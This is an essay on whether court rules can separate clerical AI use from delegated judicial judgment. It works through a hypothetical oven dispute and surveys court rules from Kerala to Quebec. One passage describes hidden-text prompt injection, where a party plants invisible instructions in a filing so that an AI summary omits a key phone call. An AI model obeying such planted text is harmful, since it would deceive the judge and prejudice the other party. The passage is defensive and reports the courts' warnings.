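# Can deployment rules reliably separate clerical AI use from delegated judgment?

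## What clerical work and judgment mean in a court

Judges and court staff in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) at work, mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs can transcribe a hearing, summarize a thousand pages of evidence or draft a judgment in a judge's style. Many courts have written rules that allow AI for clerical work and forbid it for deciding cases. Such a rule works only if people can tell the two kinds of work apart and the work classed as clerical leaves the decision to the judge.

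A clerical task, which lawyers often call "ministerial," follows a set routine and requires no judgment about the merits of a case, meaning who is right and what anyone owes. Transcribing and scheduling are typical examples. An adjudicative task settles a case or part of one by finding facts, weighing evidence, interpreting law, using discretion or giving reasons. Judgment is delegated when the rules reserve a choice for a judge or official but someone or something else in effect makes it, regardless of who signs the order.

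Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in Lee and Cantone's *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts* (2024), defines clerical, or "ministerial", acts strictly, as acts of obedience "instead of discretion, judgment, or skill". Taken literally, the word "skill" would exclude summarizing a file, because doing that well takes skill. New York Courts' *Opinion 25-86* (2025), from the state's judicial ethics committee, uses pairs of examples instead. A judge may let staff count the cash that a defendant posts for bail, but must personally decide whether a bond is enough to bring the defendant back to court. Staff may look up whether an address lies inside a boundary, but may not decide whether to refuse someone's papers because the court lacks jurisdiction.

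### One claim from filing to judgment

Suppose a bakery buys an industrial oven for $90,000, finds that it burns one side of every loaf, and sues the supplier in a US federal court. The bakery's lawyer files a complaint with the clerk's office, which many countries call the registry. Staff there number the case, randomly assign it to a judge, and keep the docket, the running record of the case, all without needing to decide whether the oven is defective.

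A law clerk has a different job despite the similar name. Law clerks assist a judge, mainly with research and writing, according to the *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts. Suppose the supplier asks the judge to dismiss the claim because the bakery complained too late. The law clerk may read both sides' papers, do further research, write a memo on the facts and the law, discuss it with the judge and draft an order for the judge's approval. The Federal Judicial Center warns law clerks not to skew their research toward the result they favor or let personal opinion influence their statement of the facts. These warnings imply that a law clerk's summary can affect how a case is decided.

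The judge refuses to throw the claim out because the two sides disagree about a phone call. The judge then hears the case without a jury. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that at trial the judge decides which evidence to admit, a deputy clerk records the witnesses and exhibits, and a court reporter takes down the proceedings so that a court of appeals can review them. The judge then finds the facts and applies the law to them. A law clerk may write the first draft of those findings, and some judges ask the parties' lawyers for proposed versions. After the judge decides, the clerk's office enters the judgment on the record.

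England and Wales divide the work in a similar way. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, published by the Ministry of Justice, court staff may perform acts "of a formal or administrative character" and may refer a matter to a judge before taking any step. Legal advisers form a middle tier. Under the ministry's *Practice Direction 2E*, they may exercise a listed set of the County Court's powers, and their decisions can be reconsidered.

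In the oven case, numbering the complaint is clearly clerical and deciding who wins is clearly adjudicative. The law clerk's memos, statements of facts and first drafts are harder to classify, and they are also where a language model can help most.

### Why the deciding belongs to a judge

The plainest reason to separate clerical work from judgment is that the law gives the power to decide to particular people. New York courts let a judge delegate that power only where the law authorizes it.

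The parties also have a right to be heard, but they cannot answer arguments or information that reach the judge in private. The National Center for State Courts warns in *AI & the courts* that AI output could arguably count as outside information of this kind. If the judge reads in a chatbot's answer that ovens of this make usually fail because of poor cleaning, the bakery has no chance to reply.

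Reasons matter because someone else has to check them. A court of appeals can correct a misreading of the contract only if the judgment shows how the judge read it. Someone also has to answer for the result. The Federal Judicial Center tells law clerks that the ultimate responsibility for a judge's duties falls on the judge. People can criticize a judge, appeal the judge's decisions and, in bad enough cases, remove the judge from office, but they have no comparable way to hold a program responsible.

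When a machine does part of the work, a judge's signature addresses some of these reasons better than others. It provides authority and a person who answers for the result. It does much less to protect the right to be heard or to support appeals, because both depend on what actually influenced the judge. Much of the disagreement over AI in courts is about how far a signature can make up for the machine's involvement.

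### What a language model does with a file

Companies train a large language model on enormous amounts of writing and then on examples of good answers. The model writes text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. When someone gives it a case file and asks for a summary, it produces the sort of text that usually follows such a request. It may copy out key sentences (extractive summarizing) or put the material into new words (abstractive summarizing). Either way, the summary leaves out some of the file. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes both methods, and its review of earlier work cautions that picking out the sentences that best predict a result can miss facts that matter legally.

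The oven file is short enough to see how much depends on what stays behind. It holds six documents:

- the contract, under which the buyer must report any defect in writing within 14 days of delivery
- the salesperson's note of a call from the baker on day 10: "Oven burning on left. Told her no need to write."
- the baker's letter of complaint, dated day 30
- a report by the bakery's engineer, who found a faulty thermostat
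- a report by the supplier's engineer, who blamed flour dust in the flue
- the bakery's cleaning log, with two weeks missing

One summary might read: "The contract required written notice of defects within 14 days. The bakery first wrote on day 30. The engineers disagree about the cause." Another might read: "The bakery reported the fault by phone on day 10, and the salesperson replied that no letter was needed. An engineer later found a faulty thermostat." Every sentence in both is true, but a judge who read only the first would probably lean toward the supplier, and one who read only the second toward the bakery.

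*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize the same texts at lengths from 200 words down to 10, and tracked what they left out as the summaries got shorter. Each model was highly consistent from run to run in what it kept, but the models' priorities only weakly matched those of human experts. Asking a model which topics mattered did not reveal what it would keep. The texts were medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts, so the results apply to court files only by analogy.

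In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 US civil rights cases from real court files, then compared the results with legal experts' summaries on a 26-item checklist. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 55% for covering the checklist facts that the experts included and about 67% for the accuracy of the checklist facts it gave, so omission was a bigger problem than invention. The models reported filing dates well but often left out settlements, and most did worse on longer files. They had these problems even though the prompt defined the items to look for. When models instead worked through the documents in chunks and extracted each item, coverage rose by 28 points on average over the top models' summaries, which suggests that models could find many of the facts but lost them when summarizing.

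These were 2025 models, and current ones probably leave out less. An "omission" here also means only that the model left out something an expert chose to include, and experts leave things out too.

The facts a model selects for a summary depend on the intended reader. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, asked two models to summarize 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions for different readers, including a judge, a prosecutor and a defense attorney. The selection of facts varied with the role, even where the instructions called for balance. The attorneys' prompts asked for arguments that helped the client, so part of the slant came from following instructions. The risk is that a later reader who sees only the finished summary cannot tell that it is slanted.

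A list of issues involves the same kind of choice. For the oven case, one list might open with "Did the bakery give written notice within 14 days?" The answer is no, which nearly decides the case. Another might open with "Did the supplier give up its right to written notice?", and then the case depends on the phone call. *The Bench Memorandum* (2018), Georgetown Law's guide to the memos that law clerks prepare for judges, points out that a reader who is asked whether a trial court "correctly" did something will expect the answer yes. The guide says this is acceptable because the memo ends in a recommendation anyway. That reason doesn't apply to a list that readers take to be neutral.

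Whoever writes an AI tool's prompt may settle the framing for every case that goes through it. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), an Indian tool for consumer disputes, has its model focus the issue list on defects, violations of consumer rights and the justification for compensation. The list also covers the other side's counterarguments, but a defense that the buyer complained too late doesn't fit any of those three headings very well.

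Drafting a judgment involves the most choices. To write a judgment against the bakery, a model has to decide whether the phone call counts, which engineer to believe or how to avoid choosing between them, and which of the bakery's arguments to answer. If the judge supplies only the outcome, the model still chooses the reasons, but if the judge supplies both in detail, the remaining work is close to typing.

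### How an output can mislead a judge

A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Models produce them because they generate likely text, and a plausible citation is likely in legal writing whether or not its source exists. Fabricated citations are one form of hallucination, which the National Center for State Courts describes as "made up responses".

Framing is the choice of which facts and issues to present, in what order and in what words. The two oven summaries frame the same file differently, though neither contains a false statement.

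Anchoring is the influence of a first figure, draft or view on a later judgment. A judge who sees a draft award of $40,000 before working out the bakery's loss may settle on a figure closer to $40,000 than they otherwise would, even after going through every receipt. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when the judge signs the draft without opening the file. More care should reduce automation bias, but it is less clear that it cures anchoring. Nor can a judge find the missing phone call by reading the summary more closely, because the summary left it out.

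An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of steps, choosing each step itself. Dou and colleagues built one that collects facts from lawsuit files. It can list the documents, read a passage, search for words, and look up, add or correct entries on a checklist. After each action the model picks another or stops, and it need not read everything. Selection therefore begins earlier, when the agent decides what to read. A model that summarizes the oven file usually receives all six documents and then leaves things out. An agent that searched the file for the word "notice" would find the contract and might never open the salesperson's note.

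### Three tests of a reliable line

A task passes the sorting test if two careful people would class it the same way, as clerical or as judgment. Giving a complaint its docket number passes, since nobody would call that judging. Default judgments do badly, because courts disagree about how to handle them. When a defendant never appears and the claim is for a definite sum, such as an unpaid loan, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 55 requires the clerk of court to enter judgment if the plaintiff asks and files proof of the amount. The rule's wording is the same across the country, but of the 88 federal districts that replied to a survey by Lee and Cantone, 36 follow it, 18 follow it in theory but almost never in practice, and 34 send every such request to a judge.

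Some of that spread may have little to do with how people class the task, since 17 districts reported that these requests are rare. But clerks' offices and judges also voiced hesitation about leaving the job to clerks. The same doubt came up at a meeting of the rule's drafting committee in 1935, where a Seattle attorney questioned whether a clerk should ever enter a judgment, while a former attorney general argued that a judge uses no more judgment in these cases than a clerk does. Summarizing the oven file is much harder to class than this task, which consists largely of checking paperwork and copying a number.

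A permitted task passes the influence test if the same judge would reach the same outcome in the same case with or without the AI's help. Turning the scanned contract into searchable text passes, barring a misread digit, because the judge reads the same words either way. A summary that omits the phone call fails if it turns a win for the bakery into a loss. A summary also fails if it changes the outcome for the better, for example by bringing up a note the judge would have missed, because the rule permitted the task on the assumption that it would not affect the outcome. Nobody can run a real case twice, so good evidence on influence has to come from experiments that give comparable judges different materials.

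The detection test is whether anyone can see a breach. Suppose a judge breaks the rules by letting a chatbot write the reasons, and the published judgment cites a case that does not exist. This breach passes the test because the losing lawyer can look for the case and find nothing. But if the judge in the oven case asks a chatbot who should win, agrees with the answer and writes the reasons unaided, the judgment looks like any other. Neither the parties nor a court of appeals can tell, and unless the court logs what its judges type, only the judge knows. If a lopsided summary has steered the judge, even the judge may not know.

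## What court rules on AI permit and forbid

Courts that have written rules on AI agree that a judge must decide the case. They agree much less about the work leading up to the decision and have tried three kinds of rule for it.

A task-based rule permits or forbids AI by the name of the task, such as "summarizing" or "legal analysis." An effect-based rule forbids any use of AI that in effect decides the outcome or the reasons, whatever the judge calls the task. A responsibility-based rule lets the judge choose which tasks to use AI for and holds the judge answerable for the result. Most courts combine these kinds of rules but usually rely mainly on one.

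The rules also differ in how firmly they bind, and an apparent prohibition is often only advice. In India, breaches of the Kerala High Court's *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary* (2025) can lead to disciplinary action. Quebec's courts call their guidelines recommendations in the press release announcing them, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). The ethics opinions from West Virginia and Michigan are also advisory.

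### Rules that name tasks

Kerala's policy dates from July 2025 and covers the state's district judges and their staff. It bars them from using AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Jhalnia's *Bench and Bot* quotes the permitted uses: "administrative assistance, legal research, transcription, translation or summarisation of case records". Summarizing the oven file therefore falls on the same list as administrative help.

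The High Court adds controls to this list. Judges should avoid ChatGPT and other cloud services unless the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved them, and courts must record every use of AI, including how a person checked the output. But these controls don't cover how a judge uses a summary to make a finding. If an approved tool leaves the phone call out of its summary and the judge then finds that the bakery gave no notice, the tool has still done only permitted work, because the judge made the finding.

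Court guidance in England and Wales sorts tasks partly by how well AI does them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists AI as potentially useful for summarizing large bodies of text, writing presentations, and administrative jobs such as transcribing meetings. It lists legal research and legal analysis as "not recommended", in the case of analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This objection is about the quality of the output, not about whether a judge ought to do the analysis, so it weakens as the models improve.

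The English guidance also has a condition that probably matters more than either list: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A judge who obeys it will see the salesperson's note even if the summary leaves it out. But the judge will save less time, and the summary may still affect how they read the note.

New York's interim policy, which accompanies the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), describes summarizing as a use of AI that "may be among its most valuable", including in preparation for "analytical legal writing". It notes that a tool can give the user at least the highlights of material that would otherwise take an enormous amount of time to review. Part of the appeal is therefore that the user might not have to read the documents, which English judges must still do.

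New York does require users to review AI output for accuracy, and to check a condensed document against the original if colleagues will rely on it or the public will see it. Users probably can't check a summary for omissions without reading the original, so the two policies may have much the same effect if people follow New York's strictly.

New York's central rule is that AI tools are "never actually engaged in the decision-making tasks" that a judge has an ethical duty to perform, but the policy doesn't list those tasks. It does list approved products, which in October 2025 included the free version of ChatGPT and a private version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Approval means that a product is technically safe, not that it suits a particular job. Under the policy, general-purpose AI is "not suitable for legal writing and legal research", yet none of the approved products is a dedicated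 legal research tool. Someone could apparently use Copilot to summarize a brief in preparation for writing an opinion, but not to write the opinion. Ballard notes in *A Code of Artificial Conduct* that judges and supervisors can also prohibit AI for specific tasks, so the permitted uses may vary from one judge's chambers to the next.

West Virginia's 2023 judicial ethics opinion places drafting between the permitted and forbidden uses of AI. According to Gray (2024), a judge may use AI for research but should "NEVER" use it to reach a conclusion on the outcome. Preparing an opinion or order with AI is "a gray area" that calls for "extreme caution". The judge should think of the program as a law clerk, choose the ruling first and then give it to the program. This protects the judge's control over the outcome fairly well, since the judge commits to one before seeing a draft. It protects control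 over the reasoning much less, because the reasons still come from the model if the judge supplies only the outcome.

### Rules that turn on the effect

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued a statement in October 2026 that relies less on lists. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the courts will adopt AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The ban on displacement depends on AI's effect, so it could cover a summary that displaces a judge's assessment of the evidence, even though the 2025 guidance, which remains in place, lists summarizing as useful.

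The English judiciary has been piloting AI in controlled settings, starting with uses it considers lower-risk. According to Scottish Legal News, these include summarizing, transcribing, redacting, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, analyzing documents, and administrative work. The pilots also test how reliable the output is and how much human checking it needs. A court would want that evidence before classing any of these tasks as safe, although accurate output could still fail the influence test.

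Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, provide enterprise-level data protection and have web access disabled. A steering group under the lead AI judge assesses each new product or use before it goes ahead. Disabling web access helps with fairness as well as security. In a dispute over a faulty oven, for example, the tool cannot fetch articles about faulty ovens that neither party has seen, though its training data may still include some of them.

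Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, announced joint guidelines in September 2026, a few months after the press reported a judgment that cited nonexistent cases. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* combines a list of tasks with a ban based on the effect of the use. Judges must not use AI if the use has the "effect or purpose" of determining the legal outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts or their relevance, or formulating the reasons (English wording from The Canadian Press, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, 2026).

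Within those limits, and under strict conditions, judges may consider using AI for:

- correcting, rephrasing or translating text they have already written, other than draft judgments
- administrative tasks that have nothing to do with judicial reasoning
- a chronology of facts that the judge has already identified
- a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of facts
- finding information in a specified source, provided the judge checks it there

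The chronology is the most carefully designed item. The judge picks out the events and the model only puts them in order, so the model has very little room to frame the case. But the judge still has to do most of the work. In the oven case, the judge would have to notice the day-10 phone call before the model could place it between delivery and the letter of complaint.

Summaries are a harder case. The Cour supérieure du Québec lets AI help only with descriptive selection, which means reporting who said or wrote what, and in what order, in a way that a reader can check against the source. AI may not help with normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

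But leaving anything out of a summary means judging what is relevant, which is how two accurate summaries of the oven file came to favor different sides. The guidelines reduce this problem by referring to summaries of one testimony, one document or one sequence of facts. A summary of the salesperson's note, for example, could hardly omit the phone call, since the note contains nothing else. Summarizing each document separately is much safer than summarizing the whole file, though it does little to help a judge who needs a summary of a single 300-page transcript.

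The word "effect" is also hard to apply, because judges know what they asked a tool to do but may not know how its answer affected them. One question on the optional checklist that accompanies the guidelines is whether the judge's instructions to the tool aim at interpreting facts or drawing conclusions, which tests only purpose. The questions about anchoring come closer to testing effect. They cover whether judges worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool and whether they kept a record of having done so. These are good questions, but they are not binding.

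English and Quebec judges have also been warned about hidden text. A party can put instructions in a document that a person won't see but a model will read, for example in white letters on a white background. A supplier could in principle hide an instruction in its defense for any AI system to leave out the phone call. A permitted task could then end up serving one side, even though the judge only asked for a description. Quebec's courts tell judges not to submit parties' documents to a tool without first checking their content, origin and format.

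Elsewhere, courts reserve decisions for the judge but don't specify how much influence from AI counts as deciding. The State Bar of Michigan's *JI-155* (2023) tells judges to distinguish using AI "to decide" from using it "to inform a decision". Under that wording, a summary or a list of issues only informs, and perhaps a recommended outcome does too. The opinion recognizes that a biased tool could influence a judge improperly, but it gives no test for telling informing from deciding when a judge reads the output and agrees with it.

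Canada's Federal Court has promised to consult the public before it uses AI, especially automated decision-making tools, to make judgments or orders. The court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this promise to the "determination of the issues raised by the parties". This phrase most naturally means deciding the issues, so it leaves open whether a law clerk may ask a model to list them. The court also counts legal research and analyzing large amounts of raw data among AI's possible benefits.

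California rejected a much broader effect-based rule. The state's AI task force discusses it in a report included with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). A member of the public had suggested banning AI for "any task that may affect the substance of an adjudicative decision". The task force objected that this would prohibit research tools from trusted legal publishers, and even a grammar checker that runs on generative AI. Quebec mostly avoids that objection by banning only uses that determine the outcome. However, a summary can strongly influence a judge without determining the outcome, and Quebec's ban would not cover it.

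### Rules that leave the choice to the judge

California's task force didn't want a list of tasks either. It expected such a list to be "both under- and overinclusive", because the risk depends on the tool and on how people use it. For example, legal research carries different risks with a purpose-built tool than with a general chatbot, and fixing the grammar of a paragraph carries different risks than writing large sections of a document. A list in a court rule would also be hard to keep up to date.

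Rule 10.430 in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires every court that doesn't prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must cover staff's use for any purpose and judges' use outside their "adjudicative role". Standard 10.80, in the same amendment, covers judges' use within that role and doesn't prohibit AI for any task. Under the standard, judges should keep nonpublic information out of public tools, take reasonable steps to correct errors and remove bias, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI in material for the public.

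California's rule for clerical work is mandatory, while its standard for judging only sets out what judges "should" do. The task force took this approach because California's Code of Judicial Ethics already requires judges to decide their cases personally. The task force thought that the code probably prohibits judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions, and it left further guidance to the judicial ethics committees.

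A committee of presiding judges and court executives asked the Judicial Council of California's task force to define "adjudicative role." The task force conceded that the term "may seem vague" but declined, partly because other rules use similar terms and partly because judges are best placed to say whether a task falls within their role. In practice, judges therefore decide which of their own tasks the term covers. A document with several authors can also be subject to different disclosure duties. If a staff attorney drafts part of a ruling with AI and the judge adopts it, the attorney comes under the rule and the judge under the standard. The task force acknowledged this problem and accepted it.

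The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance also rests on responsibility. Felsky and Eltis (2024) state in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* that no judge may delegate decision-making authority, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program". They give examples of help that doesn't count as judicial decision-making: asking a law clerk about a legal point, having an assistant proofread and format a draft, using a spell-checker, and dictating to speech recognition software. All of these except the law clerk's advice are easy to classify, and none involves a model that summarizes evidence or drafts reasons.

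The US federal courts also leave most of the choice open. In July 2025, their Administrative Office issued interim guidance that cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends that users independently verify AI output. People remain accountable for work they do with AI, and individual courts can write more detailed policies.

Judges are easier to hold accountable if others can find out what they did, but the rules mostly do little to make this possible. California's rule requires disclosure only for work that "consists entirely" of AI output, and its standard doesn't require disclosure. English judges generally have no duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Kerala's requirement to record every use is the strongest of these measures. An inspector could see from the record that a judge had asked for a summary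 the night before ruling, but not what difference the summary made.

### Five requests in the oven case

Suppose the judge hearing the oven case types five requests into an AI tool: transcribe the hearing, list the dates in the pleadings (each side's written claim or defense), summarize each side's argument, list the issues to decide, and draft reasons for an outcome the judge has already chosen. Assume the judge uses an approved tool where one exists and protects confidential information. The table shows how five sets of rules, on their most natural reading, treat each request.

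| Request | Kerala | England and Wales | New York | California | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the hearing | Yes | Probably yes; pilots include transcription | No answer; the policy does not mention it | Local policy or the judge decides | Not until the courts have evaluated a tool |
| List the dates in the pleadings | Probably yes, as a kind of summary | Probably yes; pilots include chronologies | Probably yes, as a kind of summary | Local policy or the judge decides | Yes, if the judge identifies the events first or checks each date at the source |
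| Summarize each side's argument | Yes | Yes, but the judge must read the documents | Yes, with a review for accuracy | The judge decides | No clear answer |
| List the issues to decide | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer | The judge decides | Probably no |
| Draft reasons for the chosen outcome | Probably no | Probably no | No clear answer; general-purpose tools are unsuitable | The standard allows it, but the ethics code may not | No |

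The rules come closest to agreement on the list of dates. They agree less than one might expect on transcription, but mostly for reasons unrelated to judging. Quebec's courts advise against submitting recordings to AI tools because they haven't evaluated any for the purpose, and they don't suggest that transcribing is a form of decision-making. A court can advise against or forbid a use because of security or accuracy concerns, without classing the task as judgment. People still classify transcription the same way, even though the rules on its use differ.

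Kerala, England and New York all accept an AI summary of each side's argument. In Quebec, it depends on whether the tool only describes the argument or also decides which parts of it matter, and most useful summaries do both.

The rules are least clear about the list of issues. Kerala's ban doesn't clearly cover it, because it isn't a finding or an order, though the High Court also bars AI as a substitute for legal reasoning. In England it could count as legal analysis, which the guidance advises against, or as document analysis, which the pilots include. In New York it could be preparation for legal writing or part of a decision-making task. Quebec's rules probably don't allow it, because choosing the issues means determining what is relevant, although copying out issues that the parties had numbered might pass as description.

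This gap matters because the wording of the issues can nearly settle the oven case. It also makes the answer on summaries less reassuring, because a model asked to summarize each side's argument often organizes the summary by issue without being told to. The judge then gets a list of issues from a request that three of the five sets of rules permit.

The rules in Kerala, England and Quebec lean toward forbidding judges from using AI to draft their reasons, though the first two are open to argument. A Kerala judge who had already chosen who wins might say that AI didn't "arrive at" the judgment. The reply is that the model would still supply the findings behind the reasons. West Virginia's opinion would apparently let the judge use AI this way with extreme caution.

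The same court can also change its position. In October 2025, Quebec's Superior Court approved a pilot in which some 20 judges could use AI for research, translations and draft judgments but not for deciding cases, according to *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025). The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 volunteers took part between December 2025 and March 2026. The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* limited the pilot to previously identified tasks and excluded automating legal reasoning, so the court evidently thought that AI could help draft a judgment without doing the legal reasoning. Five months after the pilot ended, the court's chief justice signed guidelines that advise against using AI to write any part of the analysis. The two positions may be compatible, since the pilot took place in a controlled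 environment and a draft judgment includes descriptive passages, which the guidelines treat more leniently. But a judge who took part could reasonably wonder whether using AI to draft a judgment is still acceptable.

The rules sort the simplest tasks reasonably well but do poorly on those in the middle. Another careful reader might fill in some cells differently, and training or an ethics committee's ruling could settle some of the blanks. But if a judge needs a committee's ruling to classify an everyday request, the rules don't yet reliably separate clerical use from delegated judgment.

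### The dispute over a simple line

The courts have a decent case for keeping these rules simple. Simple rules are easy to teach. New York requires training for every judge and employee with computer access, and it is much easier to teach them that AI may summarize but not decide than to teach them a theory of how framing influences judges. Quebec adds an easily remembered default, which is to abstain when in doubt. Simple rules also work for the extreme cases. California's task force thought it "likely uncontroversial" that judges shouldn't ask ChatGPT to decide issues or draft an opinion, and a simple rule at least makes that clear.

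Public confidence is another reason. Quebec's courts wanted to help the public understand how judges might use AI and to preserve the human element in judging, according to *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges' use of generative AI* (Carolino, 2026). A promise that no machine decides cases is easy to understand. But if people later learned that permitted summaries had changed outcomes, they would probably trust the courts less than if the courts had admitted the risk at the start.

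Courts also expect to revise their rules as they learn. New York calls its policy interim, and Quebec's courts plan to review theirs periodically. Justice Brad Hill, who chairs California's task force, told the state's Judicial Council that experts may predict a new AI ability is two years away and then, a few months later, expect it the following week. Missoula Current reports that the task force decided against recommending a ban because of this pace. That approach has left California's courts free to experiment, and most of the state's 58 superior courts had chosen to allow generative AI by March 2026 (Sawicki, 2026, *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*).

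Some critics think the rules allow too much. Of the 19 comments on California's proposal, six called for a complete ban on AI for adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders. Jhalnia worries that under Kerala's policy, a judge's review of AI output may start out careful and turn into mere ratification as the judge comes to depend on the tool. Keeping a human in charge of the final step would then offer much less protection than it seems to. Jhalnia also objects that the policy binds Kerala's district judges but not the High Court that wrote it, although a High Court judge's mistake can do more damage.

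Others think the rules help judges too little. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger calls the guidelines "a list of prohibitions and risks". Shniger thinks they leave a judge either to avoid AI whenever the position is unclear or to conclude that nobody can use it and comply. Shniger also considers the line around descriptive summaries unworkable, because it ignores how good AI is at pointing out inconsistencies.

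The complaint about prohibitions is close to right in practice, though not literally true, since the guidelines list five permitted uses. Judges may not give a tool confidential or identifiable data, draft judgments, or notes on a pending case, and they must vet the parties' documents before entering them. According to the checklist itself, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. To get a summary of the baker's letter, a judge would have to remove the names, check the file for hidden text, run the summary, and compare it with the letter, which would take longer than reading the letter. Some of these limits could loosen once Quebec's courts have their own secure tool.

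Shniger's point about inconsistencies is less convincing. Shniger agrees that judges shouldn't use AI to weigh evidence or assess credibility. But if a tool reports that the salesperson's testimony about the phone call conflicts with the note, it has taken a step toward assessing credibility. Shniger seems to disagree with the courts about where judgment begins, not just about how they wrote the guidelines.

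*The Judicious Judge's Guide*, a US handbook described in eDiscovery Today (2026), offers more practical guidance. It covers 19 uses of generative AI, including summarizing briefs, drafting routine orders and checking citations, and gives the typical kind of tool and the main safeguards for each. It still sorts uses by task, but it addresses how judges should use AI as well as whether they may. Its value for summaries depends on whether the safeguards catch omissions.

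Guidance for judges can also leave out the people who prepare their cases. The guidance in Kerala, England, New York and California covers staff, but Quebec's joint guidelines address only judges. In *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, Canadian Lawyer's survey of the country's courts, only three said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI. In a court without such rules, the judge in the oven case could avoid AI entirely and still rely on a memo whose author had asked a chatbot what the case was about.

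## How the law has treated assistants' work and reliance on scores

Judges and officials relied on assistants long before language models existed, and people who lost their cases have often complained that an assistant really made the decision. Courts have mostly answered that an assistant may do nearly anything short of deciding, as long as the judge or official thinks about the case. Most court rules on AI treat software in much the same way. Nearly a century of cases suggests that this standard, though simple, is hard to enforce.

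### Who has to consider the evidence

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that firms could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms brought 50 lawsuits. Their main complaint before the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), was that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, the oral argument or their briefs. They said he knew about the case only from private conversations with department employees.

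The government replied that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that it is enough that officials "take full legal responsibility for their decisions". The Court disagreed. An assistant secretary had heard the argument, but it was the Secretary who took responsibility for the order, and the firms claimed he had heard none of it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". The order included a statement that the Secretary had carefully considered the entire record, but the Court didn't accept this as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the law just by asserting that he had complied. It sent the case back so that the firms could try to prove their claim.

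The Court also allowed an examiner to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyze it, but the official must then "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies the findings. The opinion doesn't settle whether reading a subordinate's analysis is enough. If the judge in the oven case reads only a summary that omits the phone call, it is hard to say that the judge has considered the call, but a subordinate who sifts evidence always leaves something out.

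When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, the firms' lawyers contended, in an argument printed with the decision, that subordinates must analyze the evidence as a whole and may not choose between two inferences it supports. This would be a good standard for an AI summary, but the Court didn't rule on that ground. By then the Secretary had testified that he dipped into the bulky record, read the firms' briefs and a transcript of the argument, and discussed proposed findings with staff. The Court struck down the order because the firms never had a chance to see and answer the findings that the staff had proposed. It didn't object to how little of the record the Secretary had read. It held that fairness applies to the concluding steps of a case as well as to the taking of evidence. A summary that only the judge sees raises a similar worry, because the parties can't answer it.

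The dispute returned to the Court in 1941 as *United States v. Morgan*. This time the firms' lawyers had questioned the Secretary under oath about how closely he had studied the record and how much he had consulted subordinates. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Court that this should never have happened, because judges cannot be subjected to such questioning and officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. US courts have since allowed such questioning only rarely, for example after a strong showing of bad faith.

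The 1941 rule has a good justification. The government had warned in 1936 that tribunals could stall if every losing party could make the decision-maker testify about how carefully they had deliberated. But the rule also makes it very hard to check whether decision-makers have met their duty to consider the evidence. If the bakery suspects that the judge read only a chatbot's summary, it has grounds to complain under the 1936 ruling, but the 1941 ruling will usually stop it from finding out whether its suspicion is correct.

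### Judges who copied their reasons

Copied judgments are much easier to detect, because the losing party has the document that the judge copied. The leading American case began when a city hired a man to run its recreation programs instead of Phyllis Anderson, the only woman among eight applicants. Anderson sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge announced in a short memo that she had won, outlined the reasons, and asked her lawyer to write detailed findings. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) recounts that the appeals court had often condemned judges for leaving the findings to the winner. The court scrutinized these findings especially closely and reversed.

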